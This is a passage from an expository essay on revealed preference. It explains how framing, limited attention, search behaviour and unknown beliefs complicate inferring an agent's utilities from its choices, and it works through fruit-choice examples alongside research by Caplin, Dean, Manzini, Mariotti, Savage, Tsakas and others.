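If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two sure programmes have the same result, and so do the two risky ones. Suppose an observer treats each group as a single agent and uses the logit calculation from the hundred lunches. The estimated utility of the sure programme is then higher than that of the risky one by ln(72/28) ≈ 0.94 in the first group, and lower by ln(78/22) ≈ 1.27 in the second. No utility function over the number of survivors can give both results.

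The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant and in the same direction in 86 percent of the samples. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested a COVID version on 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. But most of the 11 other estimates he collected from that year did show the effect. His wording may also have mattered, since he wrote "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 harder to overlook.

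Those 400 people are the main reason to doubt that the two wordings describe the same option. "200 people will be saved" leaves them out, while the description of the risky programme accounts for everyone. A reader could take the sentence to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the sure programme better than one that saves exactly 200. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1995 experiment in which Kühberger stated both the number saved and the number not saved, and the effect disappeared. But DeKay and Dou (2024) compared 81 pairs of wordings in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* and found a considerable effect overall, though they could amplify, eliminate or reverse it by changing what the descriptions included. DeKay (2026) repeated this with 1,697 people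 in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, and the effect persisted among the 477 who chose between complete descriptions. Incomplete wording therefore explains only part of the reversal.

Wording can also carry information. McKenzie and colleagues note that people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. A patient who hears that 85 percent survive a treatment, rather than that 15 percent die, may reasonably guess that it does better than the alternatives. That would be a change in belief, as with the cocaine, though McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that it explains the disease problem. They also suggest that many people have no settled ranking of the two programmes, so they find either answer acceptable and the wording sways them, in which case there is no settled preference for an observer to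 measure.

It is tempting to apply Broome's rule here and say that mere wording cannot rationally matter. Kahneman and Tversky came to prefer leaving that decision to the people who make the choices, and expected them to agree that it shouldn't matter. McKenzie and colleagues showed both wordings to the same people. The sure programme got 71 percent under one and 55 percent under the other, and about a fifth of the participants showed the framing effect in their own answers. Told that only the wording differed, those people still rated responding differently as somewhat reasonable, at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. (These figures cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question.)

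An observer could treat "a programme described as saving 200" and "a programme described as letting 400 die" as two options instead of one. A pollster might want that, but a health minister who wants to know how much risk the public would accept to save lives would learn only that the answer depends on how the programme is described.

### Move the fruit

An observer can often test whether a description omits something that matters by changing that thing and estimating again. In the hundred lunches, with 70 apples and 30 bananas, suppose that one fruit or the other was always nearer the front of the counter. The apple was in front on 80 days, and the person took it on 66 of them. The banana was in front on the other 20 days, and the person took the apple on only 4 of those.

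Let a be the apple's advantage over the banana, and f the advantage of being in front. The same logit calculation as before, done separately for the two arrangements, gives:

$$a + f = \ln\frac{66}{14} \approx 1.55 \qquad\qquad a - f = \ln\frac{4}{16} \approx -1.39$$

Adding the two equations gives a ≈ 0.08, and subtracting them gives f ≈ 1.47, so this person mostly takes whatever is in front. The apple's advantage has dropped from 0.85 to almost nothing, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.54 to 0.70.

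If the kitchen had put the apple in front every day, 70 apples would have shown only that a + f ≈ 0.85, and observing more lunches would not have separated a from f. The canteen manager could still predict next month's orders, as long as the fruit stayed in the same positions. Tossing a coin each morning to decide which fruit goes in front would solve the problem, because position would then favour neither fruit on average.

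The same approach works for wording. The observer can describe each option in two or three ways, including at least one that states the good and bad results in full, and assign the versions at random. Showing each person only one version avoids reminding them of an earlier answer, but the observer has to show the same person several versions to find out who switches.

To test whether the menu itself matters to the agent, the observer can add or remove an option that the agent seldom takes. If the logit rule is right and the person cares only about the fruit they get, putting pears on the counter should not change the ratio of apples to bananas chosen. If the ratio changes, the person may care about what they leave behind, may have learned something from the pears, or may not follow the logit rule. Adding a second apple to the guest's basket is a more specific test, because it changes little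 besides whether the guest would be taking the last one.

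## Find out which options the agent noticed

Someone who takes a banana has turned down the apple only if they saw it. The calculations so far assume that the agent saw every option. Economists and marketing researchers call the options that an agent notices and compares its consideration set, which is often much smaller than the menu. The standard set-up for inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust describe assumes that the agent chooses from all feasible actions, so a driver who has never heard of a short cut appears to dislike it. A person who rates an AI system's work after seeing only part of it has not judged the rest.

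In the hundred lunches, the person took 70 apples and 30 bananas. Suppose they overlook the apple one day in five, perhaps because it is behind the bread, and take the banana on those days. That accounts for 20 of the 30 bananas. On the other 80 days they saw both fruits and took the apple 70 times and the banana 10 times. We can learn how the person compares the two fruits only from those 80 days, which give the apple a utility of ln(70/10) = ln 7 ≈ 1.95 instead of the 0.85 we get from all 100 days.

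Other guesses about what the person overlooks give very different answers:

| What the person overlooks | Days they see both | Apples on those days | Apple's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 0.85 |
| The apple, one day in ten | 90 | 70 | 1.25 |
| The apple, one day in five | 80 | 70 | 1.95 |
| The apple, three days in ten | 70 | 70 | No upper limit |
| The banana, four days in ten | 60 | 30 | 0 |
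| The banana, six days in ten | 40 | 10 | −1.10 |

All six rows fit the record of 70 and 30 equally well. The sister needs to know which row is true because she will hand her sibling the fruit, so what the sibling would have noticed on a counter no longer matters.

### Take an option away

An observer who allows for inattention but assumes nothing about it learns nothing about the agent's preferences from their choices, since the agent may have noticed only the option they chose. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) adds the assumption that removing an option the agent didn't notice doesn't change what they notice. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the set of options the agent notices on menu S, then Γ(S \ {x}) = Γ(S) whenever x ∉ Γ(S).

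The assumption that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the agent notices holds for a shopper who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, and for anyone who doesn't know the options they miss exist. It can fail for someone who skims a page of search results and misses the fifth, because if that result disappears, another moves up from the next page and they may notice it.

Suppose an agent picks x from a menu, but picks something else once y is removed. If the agent hadn't noticed y, then under this assumption they would have compared the same options both times and picked x again. So they noticed y, and since they picked x from the full menu, they prefer x to y.

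Suppose a person chooses coffee from {coffee, tea, water}, coffee from {coffee, tea}, tea from {tea, water} and water from {coffee, water}. No ranking fits these choices if the person notices every option. But removing tea from the full menu changes the choice from coffee to water, so the person noticed the tea and prefers coffee to it. We can't tell where water ranks. The person may like it best but overlook it whenever tea is available, or like it least but overlook coffee when only coffee and water are available.

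The rule can even correct a direct comparison. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but only walks down the first aisle, which has room for two products. The shop always puts cornflakes and oats there when it has them. Muesli can't go beside cornflakes because both come in big boxes, and granola gets whatever space is left. So the shopper buys cornflakes when the shop has only cornflakes and muesli, and never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock. A welfare criterion proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would therefore rank cornflakes above muesli, even though the shopper prefers muesli.

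Now suppose the shop starts with all four. The shopper buys oats at first, switches to muesli when the cornflakes run out, and switches to granola when the oats run out too. By the removal rule, they prefer oats to cornflakes and muesli to oats, and therefore muesli to cornflakes.

The method has an awkward feature, which is that it learns least from the most consistent agents. If someone's choices fit a ranking perfectly, removing an option they didn't choose never changes their choice, so the rule never applies. They may have compared everything, or they may have noticed only what they took, in which case their choices reveal no preferences at all. Of the 24 ways of choosing among three drinks, the six consistent ones are exactly those from which this rule infers nothing. (The other 18 all fit the model as well, so an observer needs at least four options to prove it wrong.)

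The observer can fill the gap with more assumptions or more data. If they can assume that the agent always notices at least two options, then every choice from a pair is a comparison of both. Website logs or eye-tracking may also show that the agent noticed an option but chose another, in which case the chosen option ranks higher.

### Give each option a chance of being noticed

When choices vary from day to day, their frequencies contain more information. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that the agent has a fixed ranking and notices each option a with its own probability γ(a), independently of the others and whatever else is on the menu. The agent takes the best option they notice, or nothing if they notice none. To end up with a, they must notice a and miss everything better, so the probability of choosing a from menu A is

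$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a)\prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a}\bigl(1 - \gamma(b)\bigr)$$

where b ≻ a means that the agent prefers b to a.

Suppose another diner takes an apple at 60 lunches in 100, a banana at 20 and no fruit at 20. If they prefer apples, they notice the apple with probability 0.6. They take a banana when they miss the apple and notice the banana, so 0.4 × γ(banana) = 0.2, and γ(banana) = 0.5. If they prefer bananas, the same steps give 0.2 for the banana and 0.75 for the apple. The two-fruit menu can't tell these apart, and logit choice with full attention fits it too. Offering one fruit at a time separates all three:

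| Menu | Prefers apples, may overlook fruit | Prefers bananas, may overlook fruit | Logit choice, notices everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits | 60% apple, 20% banana | 60% apple, 20% banana | 60% apple, 20% banana |
| Apple only | 60% apple | 75% apple | 75% apple |
| Banana only | 50% banana | 20% banana | 50% banana |

In this model, removing an option raises the shares of worse options and leaves the shares of better ones unchanged. Under logit choice, removing any option raises the shares of all the rest.

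The person in the original hundred lunches never went without fruit, which makes their ranking harder to infer. Manzini and Mariotti show that if the person keeps looking until they notice something, either ranking fits their choices between two options. Offering one fruit at a time doesn't help, because they will take it every time. Adding a third fruit might help. If adding pears raises the ratio of apples to bananas chosen, then the person ranks apples first, pears second and bananas third, because when they miss the apple they now sometimes take a pear instead of a banana.

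All this depends on each option having the same chance of being noticed in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if this chance can vary freely between menus, any ranking of the options fits any set of choice frequencies in which every option has some chance of being chosen and some chance of being passed over.

### When attention is itself a choice

People often decide how closely to examine their options. A shopper may read every label when buying a car seat and none when buying salt. According to the theory of rational inattention, people examine their options as long as they expect the gain to be worth the effort. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) worked out how to test this without knowing how much effort it takes.

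The test needs richer data than a list of choices. The observer must know the facts that the agent had to find out, and how often the agent took each action when those facts differed. In a canteen, that would mean recording how often someone took the apple on days when it was bruised and on days when it was sound. Caplin and Dean then require two things:

- *No improving action switches.* Collect all the occasions on which the agent took a particular action. Given how often each state of the world held on those occasions, no other available action would have done better on average.
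- *No improving attention cycles.* The agent could not have raised its total payoff by reassigning its attention among the problems it faced, for example by giving one problem the attention it gave another and vice versa.

Their example shows how the second condition works. Two states are equally likely. In one problem the correct action pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and in the other problem it pays 10 in both. A wrong action pays nothing. The agent is right two-thirds of the time in the first problem and three-quarters of the time in the second, so the average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If the agent had swapped its attention between the two problems, the payoffs would have been 11.25 and about 6.67, or 17.92 in total. Swapping would have taken no extra effort, so no cost of attention can explain what this agent did.

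The utilities here were known, but the conditions can still rule out some patterns of choice when they are not. For example, suppose someone is choosing between sealed boxes. Box A holds an apple if a coin landed heads and a banana if it landed tails, box B holds the reverse, and box C always holds an apple. Offered all three, they always work out how the coin landed and take whichever of A and B holds the apple. Offered only A and B, they always take A. The first pattern suggests that they prefer apples and don't mind working out how the coin landed, since they could have got an apple from C without doing so. But then they should also have worked it out when offered only A and B. No utilities and beliefs can explain both patterns unless they are indifferent between the fruits.

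Caplin and Dean also ran experiments in which New York University students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to judge, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. The students learned more when a right answer paid more, which a fixed limit on attention can't explain.

In another of the experiments, 45 students could take 23 for certain, or an option that paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. Counting the balls could add at most 2 to their payoff, so it was hardly worth the trouble. The researchers then added an option that paid up to 40 with 49 red balls and as little as nothing with 51. This gave students a reason to count, and those who concluded that there were 51 red balls could then choose the 21-or-25 option for its higher payoff. As the theory predicts, the new option changed how often students chose the old ones. Under logit choice, adding an option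 can never make another more popular, so an observer who assumed logit choice would have to conclude that the students' tastes had changed.

An observer who wants to estimate utilities this way usually has to assume a formula for how much effort attention takes. The standard formula, which measures effort by the reduction in uncertainty, is doubtful. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) confirmed that people respond to incentives, but not in the way this formula predicts. A more flexible formula that made some states harder to tell apart than others fitted better. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) showed that a rationally inattentive agent considers only some of the options, and that its beliefs before looking partly determine which ones.

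### Watch the agent search

Observing what the agent looks at would be simpler. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, offered students amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Presumably everyone prefers more money, so the researchers knew the right ranking in advance. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices from menus of 10, 20 or 40 amounts, with no time limit. They missed the largest amount 38 percent of the time, at an average cost of $3.12 a round. They missed it 7 percent of the time when the menu had 10 short strings and 65 percent of the time when it had 40 long ones.

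In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. The computer picked a random moment and paid them for whatever they had selected then, so they had reason to keep their best find so far selected. Nearly all their switches were to larger sums. They also tended to stop once they had found something good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The estimated stopping point was about $9.50 with ten short sums and $15.50 with forty. About half the students worked down the screen, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom.

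An observer with only the final choices might put the misses down to noise. Caplin and colleagues tested a version of that explanation, in which students read every sum but miscalculate. It needed implausibly large errors, and even then predicted that students would do better on large, complicated menus than they did. It also couldn't account for switches that were nearly always upwards. (Adding up long sums is hard work, though, and people probably overlook less on a fruit counter.)

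Recording how an agent searches can recover some of the information about preferences that inattention hides. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) argues that a final choice may only show that the agent was unaware of something better. But someone who puts back a banana to take an apple has seen both. If they never picked up an option, they may have rejected it at a glance or never looked at it. The order of search doesn't settle this reliably. When students chose among long sums listed on a screen, even those who generally searched from the top down departed from that order about 42 percent of the time, so a student who selected the tenth sum had not necessarily examined the nine above it.

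Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of which options a person noticed. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people choose well among the items they see, but look more often at certain parts of the display, which biases their choices. Where they looked first was unrelated to how much they liked the items. This gives some support to the assumption behind the calculation of 1.95, that the person was no more likely to overlook the apple on days when they wanted it less.

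### Compare the effects of two prices

Researchers who study markets can seldom track buyers' eye movements. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) showed how to estimate attention from purchases alone. If buyers consider every product, a small change in the price of A affects demand for B exactly as much as the same change in the price of B affects demand for A. If a price change also affects what people notice, the two effects differ, and researchers can use the size of the difference to estimate how likely people are to consider each product.

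For example, suppose 20 percent of an insurer's customers look at a rival plan each year, and half of those switch, so the rival gets 10 percent. If the rival cuts its premium by $10, 60 percent of those who look will switch, and its share rises to 12 percent. If the customers' own premium rises by $10 instead, the difference between the plans is the same, but 30 percent of customers look because of the increase. The rival's share is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. If every customer always compared both plans, the two changes would have the same effect.

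Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method in a laboratory and recovered both people's preferences and their chances of considering each item from final choices alone. They then applied it to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people. The method depends on attention being the cause of the asymmetry. Even if customers had been comparing plans all along, more of them might leave over a price increase they resent than would switch for a rival's discount.

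### Overlooked or unwanted?

Some cases look the same however long the observer watches. When one fruit was always in front, the person took the apple on 66 of the 80 days when it was in front and on 4 of the 20 days when the banana was. The earlier calculation treated this as a taste for whatever is in front, worth 1.47. But suppose the person always notices the front fruit, notices the back one with probability q, and takes the apple with probability r when they notice both. Then

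$$q(1 - r) = \frac{14}{80} = 0.175 \qquad\qquad qr = \frac{4}{20} = 0.2$$

Adding the two equations gives q = 0.375, so r ≈ 0.53 and the apple's utility is about 0.13. On this account, the person has no preference for the front position but misses the back fruit more than half the time. Both accounts fit the recorded choices exactly. To tell them apart, the canteen could name both fruits aloud each day, in random order. If the person had been overlooking the back fruit, they will now take the apple about 53 percent of the time wherever it is, but if they like what is in front, the old pattern will continue.

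Even the removal test can't distinguish inattention from a passing mood. Manzini and Mariotti point out that an agent who notices an option with probability 0.6 makes the same choices as one who always notices it but is in the mood for it with probability 0.6, and otherwise would rather have nothing. But if a waiter mistakenly brings a dish the diner ranks above the one they ordered, a diner who had missed it on the menu will be pleased, while one who wasn't in the mood for it will be annoyed.

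## Establish what the agent believed

Someone who sees both fruits and takes the banana may prefer apples but think this one is made of wax. When an agent is unsure what an option will bring, logit choice depends on expected utilities. The 0.85 from the hundred lunches then measures how far the apple's expected utility exceeds the banana's, and the observer needs to know the person's beliefs to infer the utility of a real apple from it.

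Keep the banana's utility at 0, and suppose that a wax apple has a utility of −2, because it means a mouthful of wax and no fruit. If the person gives probability 0.2 to the apple being wax, the utility u of a real apple satisfies

$$0.8u + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.8u - 0.4 = 0.85$$

so u ≈ 1.56, nearly twice the earlier figure. Other beliefs give other answers:

| Probability the person gives to wax | Utility of a real apple |
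|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.70 |

All four rows predict 70 apples and 30 bananas. Doubts about the banana instead lower the utility we infer for the apple. Suppose the person is sure of the apple but thinks the banana is equally likely to be ripe, with utility 0, or overripe, with utility −3. The banana's expected utility is −1.5, so the apple's utility is −1.5 + 0.85 = −0.65. This person prefers a ripe banana to an apple but still takes the apple 70 times in 100.

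Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, pushes Hausman's argument about belief to the extreme conclusion that any set of choices fits any set of preferences, given suitable beliefs. He adds that knowing an agent's beliefs is still not enough to infer their preferences from their choices. An investor who wants the larger return, and expects soybeans to beat a mutual fund, may buy the mutual fund by mistake or on impulse. An observer who knew what the investor expected would then wrongly conclude that the investor prefers to earn less.

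### Ramsey's coin

In 1926 Ramsey used choices between gambles to measure an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as "this coin will land heads" for most people.

The observer first checks that the agent gives the proposition a probability of one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the test is whether the agent is indifferent between two gambles that swap the prizes, such as "a tart if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, a tart if tails". With P for the probability of heads, and t and n for the utilities of the tart and of nothing, indifference means that

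$$Pt + (1-P)n = Pn + (1-P)t$$

which simplifies to (2P − 1)(t − n) = 0. Since the agent isn't indifferent between a tart and nothing, P must be 1/2.

The observer can now use the coin to measure utilities. They assign a utility of 1 to the tart and 0 to getting nothing. If the agent finds an apple exactly as good as tossing the coin for a tart or nothing, the apple's utility is 0.5. If the agent finds a banana exactly as good as tossing the coin for an apple or nothing, the banana's utility is 0.25. The observer can divide the scale as finely as they like by using further tosses.

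With these utilities, the observer can measure the probability the agent gives to any other event, such as rain this afternoon. Suppose the agent finds a banana exactly as good as a ticket that gives them a tart if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The ticket's expected utility equals the probability they give to rain, so that probability is 0.25, the utility of the banana.

This last step assumes that the agent wants a tart just as much in the rain as in the dry. Ramsey's theory avoids this assumption by treating outcomes as whole courses of the world, including the weather, so "a tart in the rain" and "a tart in the dry" each have their own utility. But to measure those utilities with the coin, the observer would have to offer a tart in the rain on heads and a tart in the dry on tails. The observer would therefore need to control the weather, like the experimenter Ramsey imagined, who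 had the power of the Almighty.

### Savage's bets

Savage's 1954 method begins with the agent's preferences over acts, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. The set of acts is very large and includes every way of assigning outcomes to states. The method needs no neutral coin at the start.

The observer can infer the agent's beliefs from bets with the same prize. If the agent would rather win a tart if it rains than win the same tart if it stays dry, they think rain is more likely. To measure the probability they give to rain, the observer can compare rain with a draw from a hundred tickets that the agent considers equally likely. If the agent is indifferent between winning a tart if it rains and winning one if any of tickets 1 to 25 is drawn, that probability is 0.25. The observer can then infer utilities from gambles with known probabilities, as with the apple that was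 as good as a two-thirds chance of a ripe banana.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they fit expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities, and with utilities that are fixed apart from the zero point and the unit. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg warn against concluding that the agent really has those probabilities and utilities. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps all his old preferences between acts. The theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities. To rule out such a mismatch, an observer has to assume that the agent forms preferences by weighting utilities by beliefs, which is an assumption about the choice rule.

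### Four times the prize in the rain

Even an agent who maximises expected utility may have beliefs that differ from the ones Savage's method assigns. The method yields a single set of probabilities because it assumes a prize is equally valuable in every state. Without that assumption, many sets of probabilities fit the same choices.

Suppose someone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. They may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value the prize equally either way. Or they may think rain has a probability of 0.2 and value the prize four times as much in the rain, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

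The same thing works for any number of states and any acts. In an expected utility, each state s contributes its probability P(s) times the utility u_s(x) of the outcome x that the agent gets there. For any positive number k_s,

$$P(s)\,u_s(x) = \frac{P(s)}{k_s} \times k_s u_s(x)$$

So we can multiply the utilities in each state by any positive factor, as long as we divide that state's probability by the same factor. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total fixes that. This division changes every act's expected utility in the same proportion, so the agent's ranking of acts stays the same. In the rain example, the factors are 4 for rain and 1 for dry. The probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.125 and 0.5, and dividing by their total of 0.625 gives 0.2 and 0.8.

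Utility is state-dependent when the same prize is worth more to someone in one state than in another. To illustrate the problem, Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If she buys it, she gains $90,000 if he doesn't recover and loses $10,000 if he does. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must give recovery a probability of 0.9. But she loves her husband and may value money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, her indifference implies a probability of only 0.1.

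The difference doesn't matter to an insurer who wants to predict which policies she will buy, because both interpretations predict the same purchases. But suppose an adviser has to decide for her, and knows from the medical records that her husband's real chance of recovery is one half. If money is worth the same to her either way, the expected gain from the insurance is 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40, in thousands of dollars, and the adviser should buy it. If money is worth 81 times as much when he recovers, the result is 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 × 81 = −360, and the adviser should turn it down. Anyone who wants to combine a person's utilities with better information than the person had must first separate the utilities from the beliefs.

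In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) argues that people often want to know an agent's beliefs for reasons other than predicting the agent's choices. An investor may want to know what a property expert really thinks about house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Tsakas says some early theorists saw no problem with the equal-value convention, because it predicts choices between acts as well as the truth does. But Savage himself conceded in a letter to the game theorist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along.

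Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from choices. If someone prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and the reverse when it doesn't, no single utility function over the two prizes will fit their bets. The same is true of a woman who would gamble with money if her husband recovered but not if he stayed ill. But a constant factor, like the 4 or the 81, can't be detected from the bets.

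### Dollars or yen

Betting with a prize that is assumed to have the same value in all circumstances, such as money, doesn't avoid the problem. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016; first published in 1990) shows that an observer can treat different prizes as constant in value and get different, equally good representations of the same preferences.

A trader is waiting for a central bank's decision on interest rates. If the bank raises rates, a dollar will buy 100 yen, and if it doesn't, a dollar will buy 150. The trader is indifferent between winning one dollar if rates rise and winning one dollar if they don't. An observer who assumes a dollar is worth the same to the trader either way concludes that the trader assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rise.

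The trader must also be indifferent between 100 yen if rates rise and 150 yen if they don't, because each sum is worth a dollar in the case where it is paid. An observer who treats the yen's value as constant solves 100p = 150(1 − p) and gets a probability of 0.6 that rates rise. Both observers applied Savage's method to the same preferences, and nothing in those preferences favours either currency.

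### More than ordinary bets

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to supplement choices between ordinary bets by asking what the agent would choose if the states had given probabilities. The observer might say to the wife, "Suppose the chance of recovery were one half. What is the most you would pay for the insurance?" If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she should answer $50,000. If it is worth 81 times as much when he recovers, she should answer about $1,220, because 81 × $1,220 is roughly the $98,780 left of the $100,000 after she has paid. Once the observer knows the factor of 81, he can infer her real belief from her real choice at $10,000.

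Schervish and colleagues' own remedy uses imaginary acts in which a separate experiment, such as a spin of a wheel, determines both the prize and the state. The wife would compare "red: he recovers and you get $10,000" with "black: he doesn't recover and you get $50,000". Nobody can offer her this choice, and Ramsey's experimenter can't make it rain, so both methods rely on what people say they would choose in imagined situations. Samuelson's approach was meant to avoid relying on such evidence.

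Tsakas's survey of this work also covers methods that use real choices. Jacques Drèze's 1961 approach applies when agents can affect which state comes about, because their efforts to bring about a state are evidence of how much they want it. It can't work for a state that is already settled. Jay Lu's 2019 method uses changes in an agent's choices when the observer supplies new information, but it may need a lot of data.

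Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy, that the agent has no reason to care about once the first is settled. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells the wife which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which pill he took. The observer can therefore use ordinary bets on the pill to measure how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't.

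Suppose these two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. They must average out to the 0.5 that she knows to be the overall chance of the drug, so if x is the probability she gives to recovery in the trial, 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, and x = 0.25. That is enough to fill in all her beliefs:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

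If he got the placebo, she gives recovery a probability of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. A placebo shouldn't change his chances, so this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. Together with her indifference about the insurance, this probability gives the factor of 81.

The method drops the absurd assumption that she has no stake in her husband's health. It assumes instead that she has no further stake in the pill, accepts the announced odds and thinks the placebo does nothing. It also assumes that she expects the drug to make a difference, since otherwise the two probabilities would be equal and x could be anything. Her bets can test this last assumption if she has no further stake in the pill. They may refute the other assumptions but can never confirm them. A drug with unpleasant side effects would be a bad proxy, because she would care whether he had taken it.

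### What observers do in practice

Most observers use one of four simpler remedies.

| Remedy | What the observer assumes |
|---|---|
| Assume rational expectations | The agent's beliefs match the true probabilities |
| Tell the agent the odds | The agent understands the odds, believes them and uses them |
| Ask the agent | The answer is honest, and the same belief guides the choice |
| Offer bets | The agent values the prize equally whichever way the event turns out |

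An observer who has only a record of past behaviour usually assumes rational expectations. With enough data, the observer can estimate the true probabilities from what happened and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It is more plausible for someone who has faced the same situation many times than for someone buying their first house.

Suppose that only 5 percent of the kitchen's apples are wax, but the person believes that 20 percent are. An observer who assumes rational expectations solves 0.95u − 0.1 = 0.85 and reports a utility of 1.00 instead of 1.56. The fit is perfect, so the error stays hidden unless the person's belief changes. If they gradually learn that wax apples are rare, their share of apples will rise from 70 to about 80 percent, with no change in their tastes. When someone new to a situation shows a drift like this,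 it suggests that their early choices reflected mistaken beliefs.

Telling people the odds works in a laboratory, and sometimes in a canteen. If the kitchen cuts a slice out of every apple to show that it is real, a person who had suspected that one apple in five was fake will now take the apple about 83 times in 100, and the observer can infer that u ≈ 1.56. Someone who never doubted the apples will still take one 70 times in 100.

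The observer can then find the utility of a wax apple, which was only a guess until now, by announcing that one apple in five is wax. If the share of apples falls back to 70 percent, then 0.8 × 1.56 + 0.2w = 0.85, so w ≈ −2. Because the share was also 70 percent before any announcement, the person must have originally believed that the probability of an apple being wax was about 0.2. These inferences assume that the person believes the announcements.

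The most direct way to find out what people believed is to ask them. In 2004 Charles Manski argued that economists should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities and analyse these alongside their choices, instead of assuming rational expectations. Many economists had distrusted such answers because people have little reason to answer carefully. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" may just mean that they have no idea. Someone who has never liked apples may also exaggerate the risk of wax when asked to explain their choice.

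### A bet that rewards the true answer

Bets give people a reason to be careful. Köszegi and Rabin describe a version with one prize, a dollar, and a varying chance of winning it. The observer then needs to know only that the person prefers a higher chance of a dollar to a lower one, not how they feel about larger or smaller sums.

Suppose the event is that a coin lands tails.

1. The person names a cutoff, q, between 0 and 1.
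2. The experimenter draws a random number, r, between 0 and 1.
3. If r is below q, the person bets on tails. If tails comes up, they win the dollar with probability 1 − r.
4. Otherwise the person bets on heads. If heads comes up, they win the dollar with probability r.

For someone who gives tails probability p, the bet on tails wins with probability p(1 − r), and the bet on heads wins with probability (1 − p)r. The bet on tails is better exactly when r is less than p, so the person does best by setting q equal to p. Suppose someone gives tails probability 0.55 but names 0.7, and the random number is 0.6. They bet on tails and win with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. Had they answered honestly, they would have bet on heads and won with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27.

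Köszegi and Rabin then imagine a person who names a cutoff of 0.50 before seeing any flips of a fair coin, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails in a row. She may like betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails for its own sake, or she may believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Her choices alone can't rule out the first explanation, but Köszegi and Rabin call it wacky, and it is little help in predicting what she will do elsewhere.

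Once the observer accepts that she is mistaken, her other choices reveal her tastes. After six heads, she chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, over the reverse. At the true odds, both arrangements give her an even chance of each berry, so an observer who assumed rational expectations could not explain why she cared. At her own odds, with b and h for the utilities of blueberries and huckleberries, her choice means that

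$$0.55b + 0.45h > 0.45b + 0.55h$$

which holds only if b is greater than h. She likes blueberries better and has attached them to the side she thinks is due. After six tails she chooses the opposite arrangement, which fits, and before any flips she is indifferent, which also fits. If she simply enjoyed betting on change, or if berries were worth more to her after some flips than others, these choices would reveal nothing about her taste in berries.

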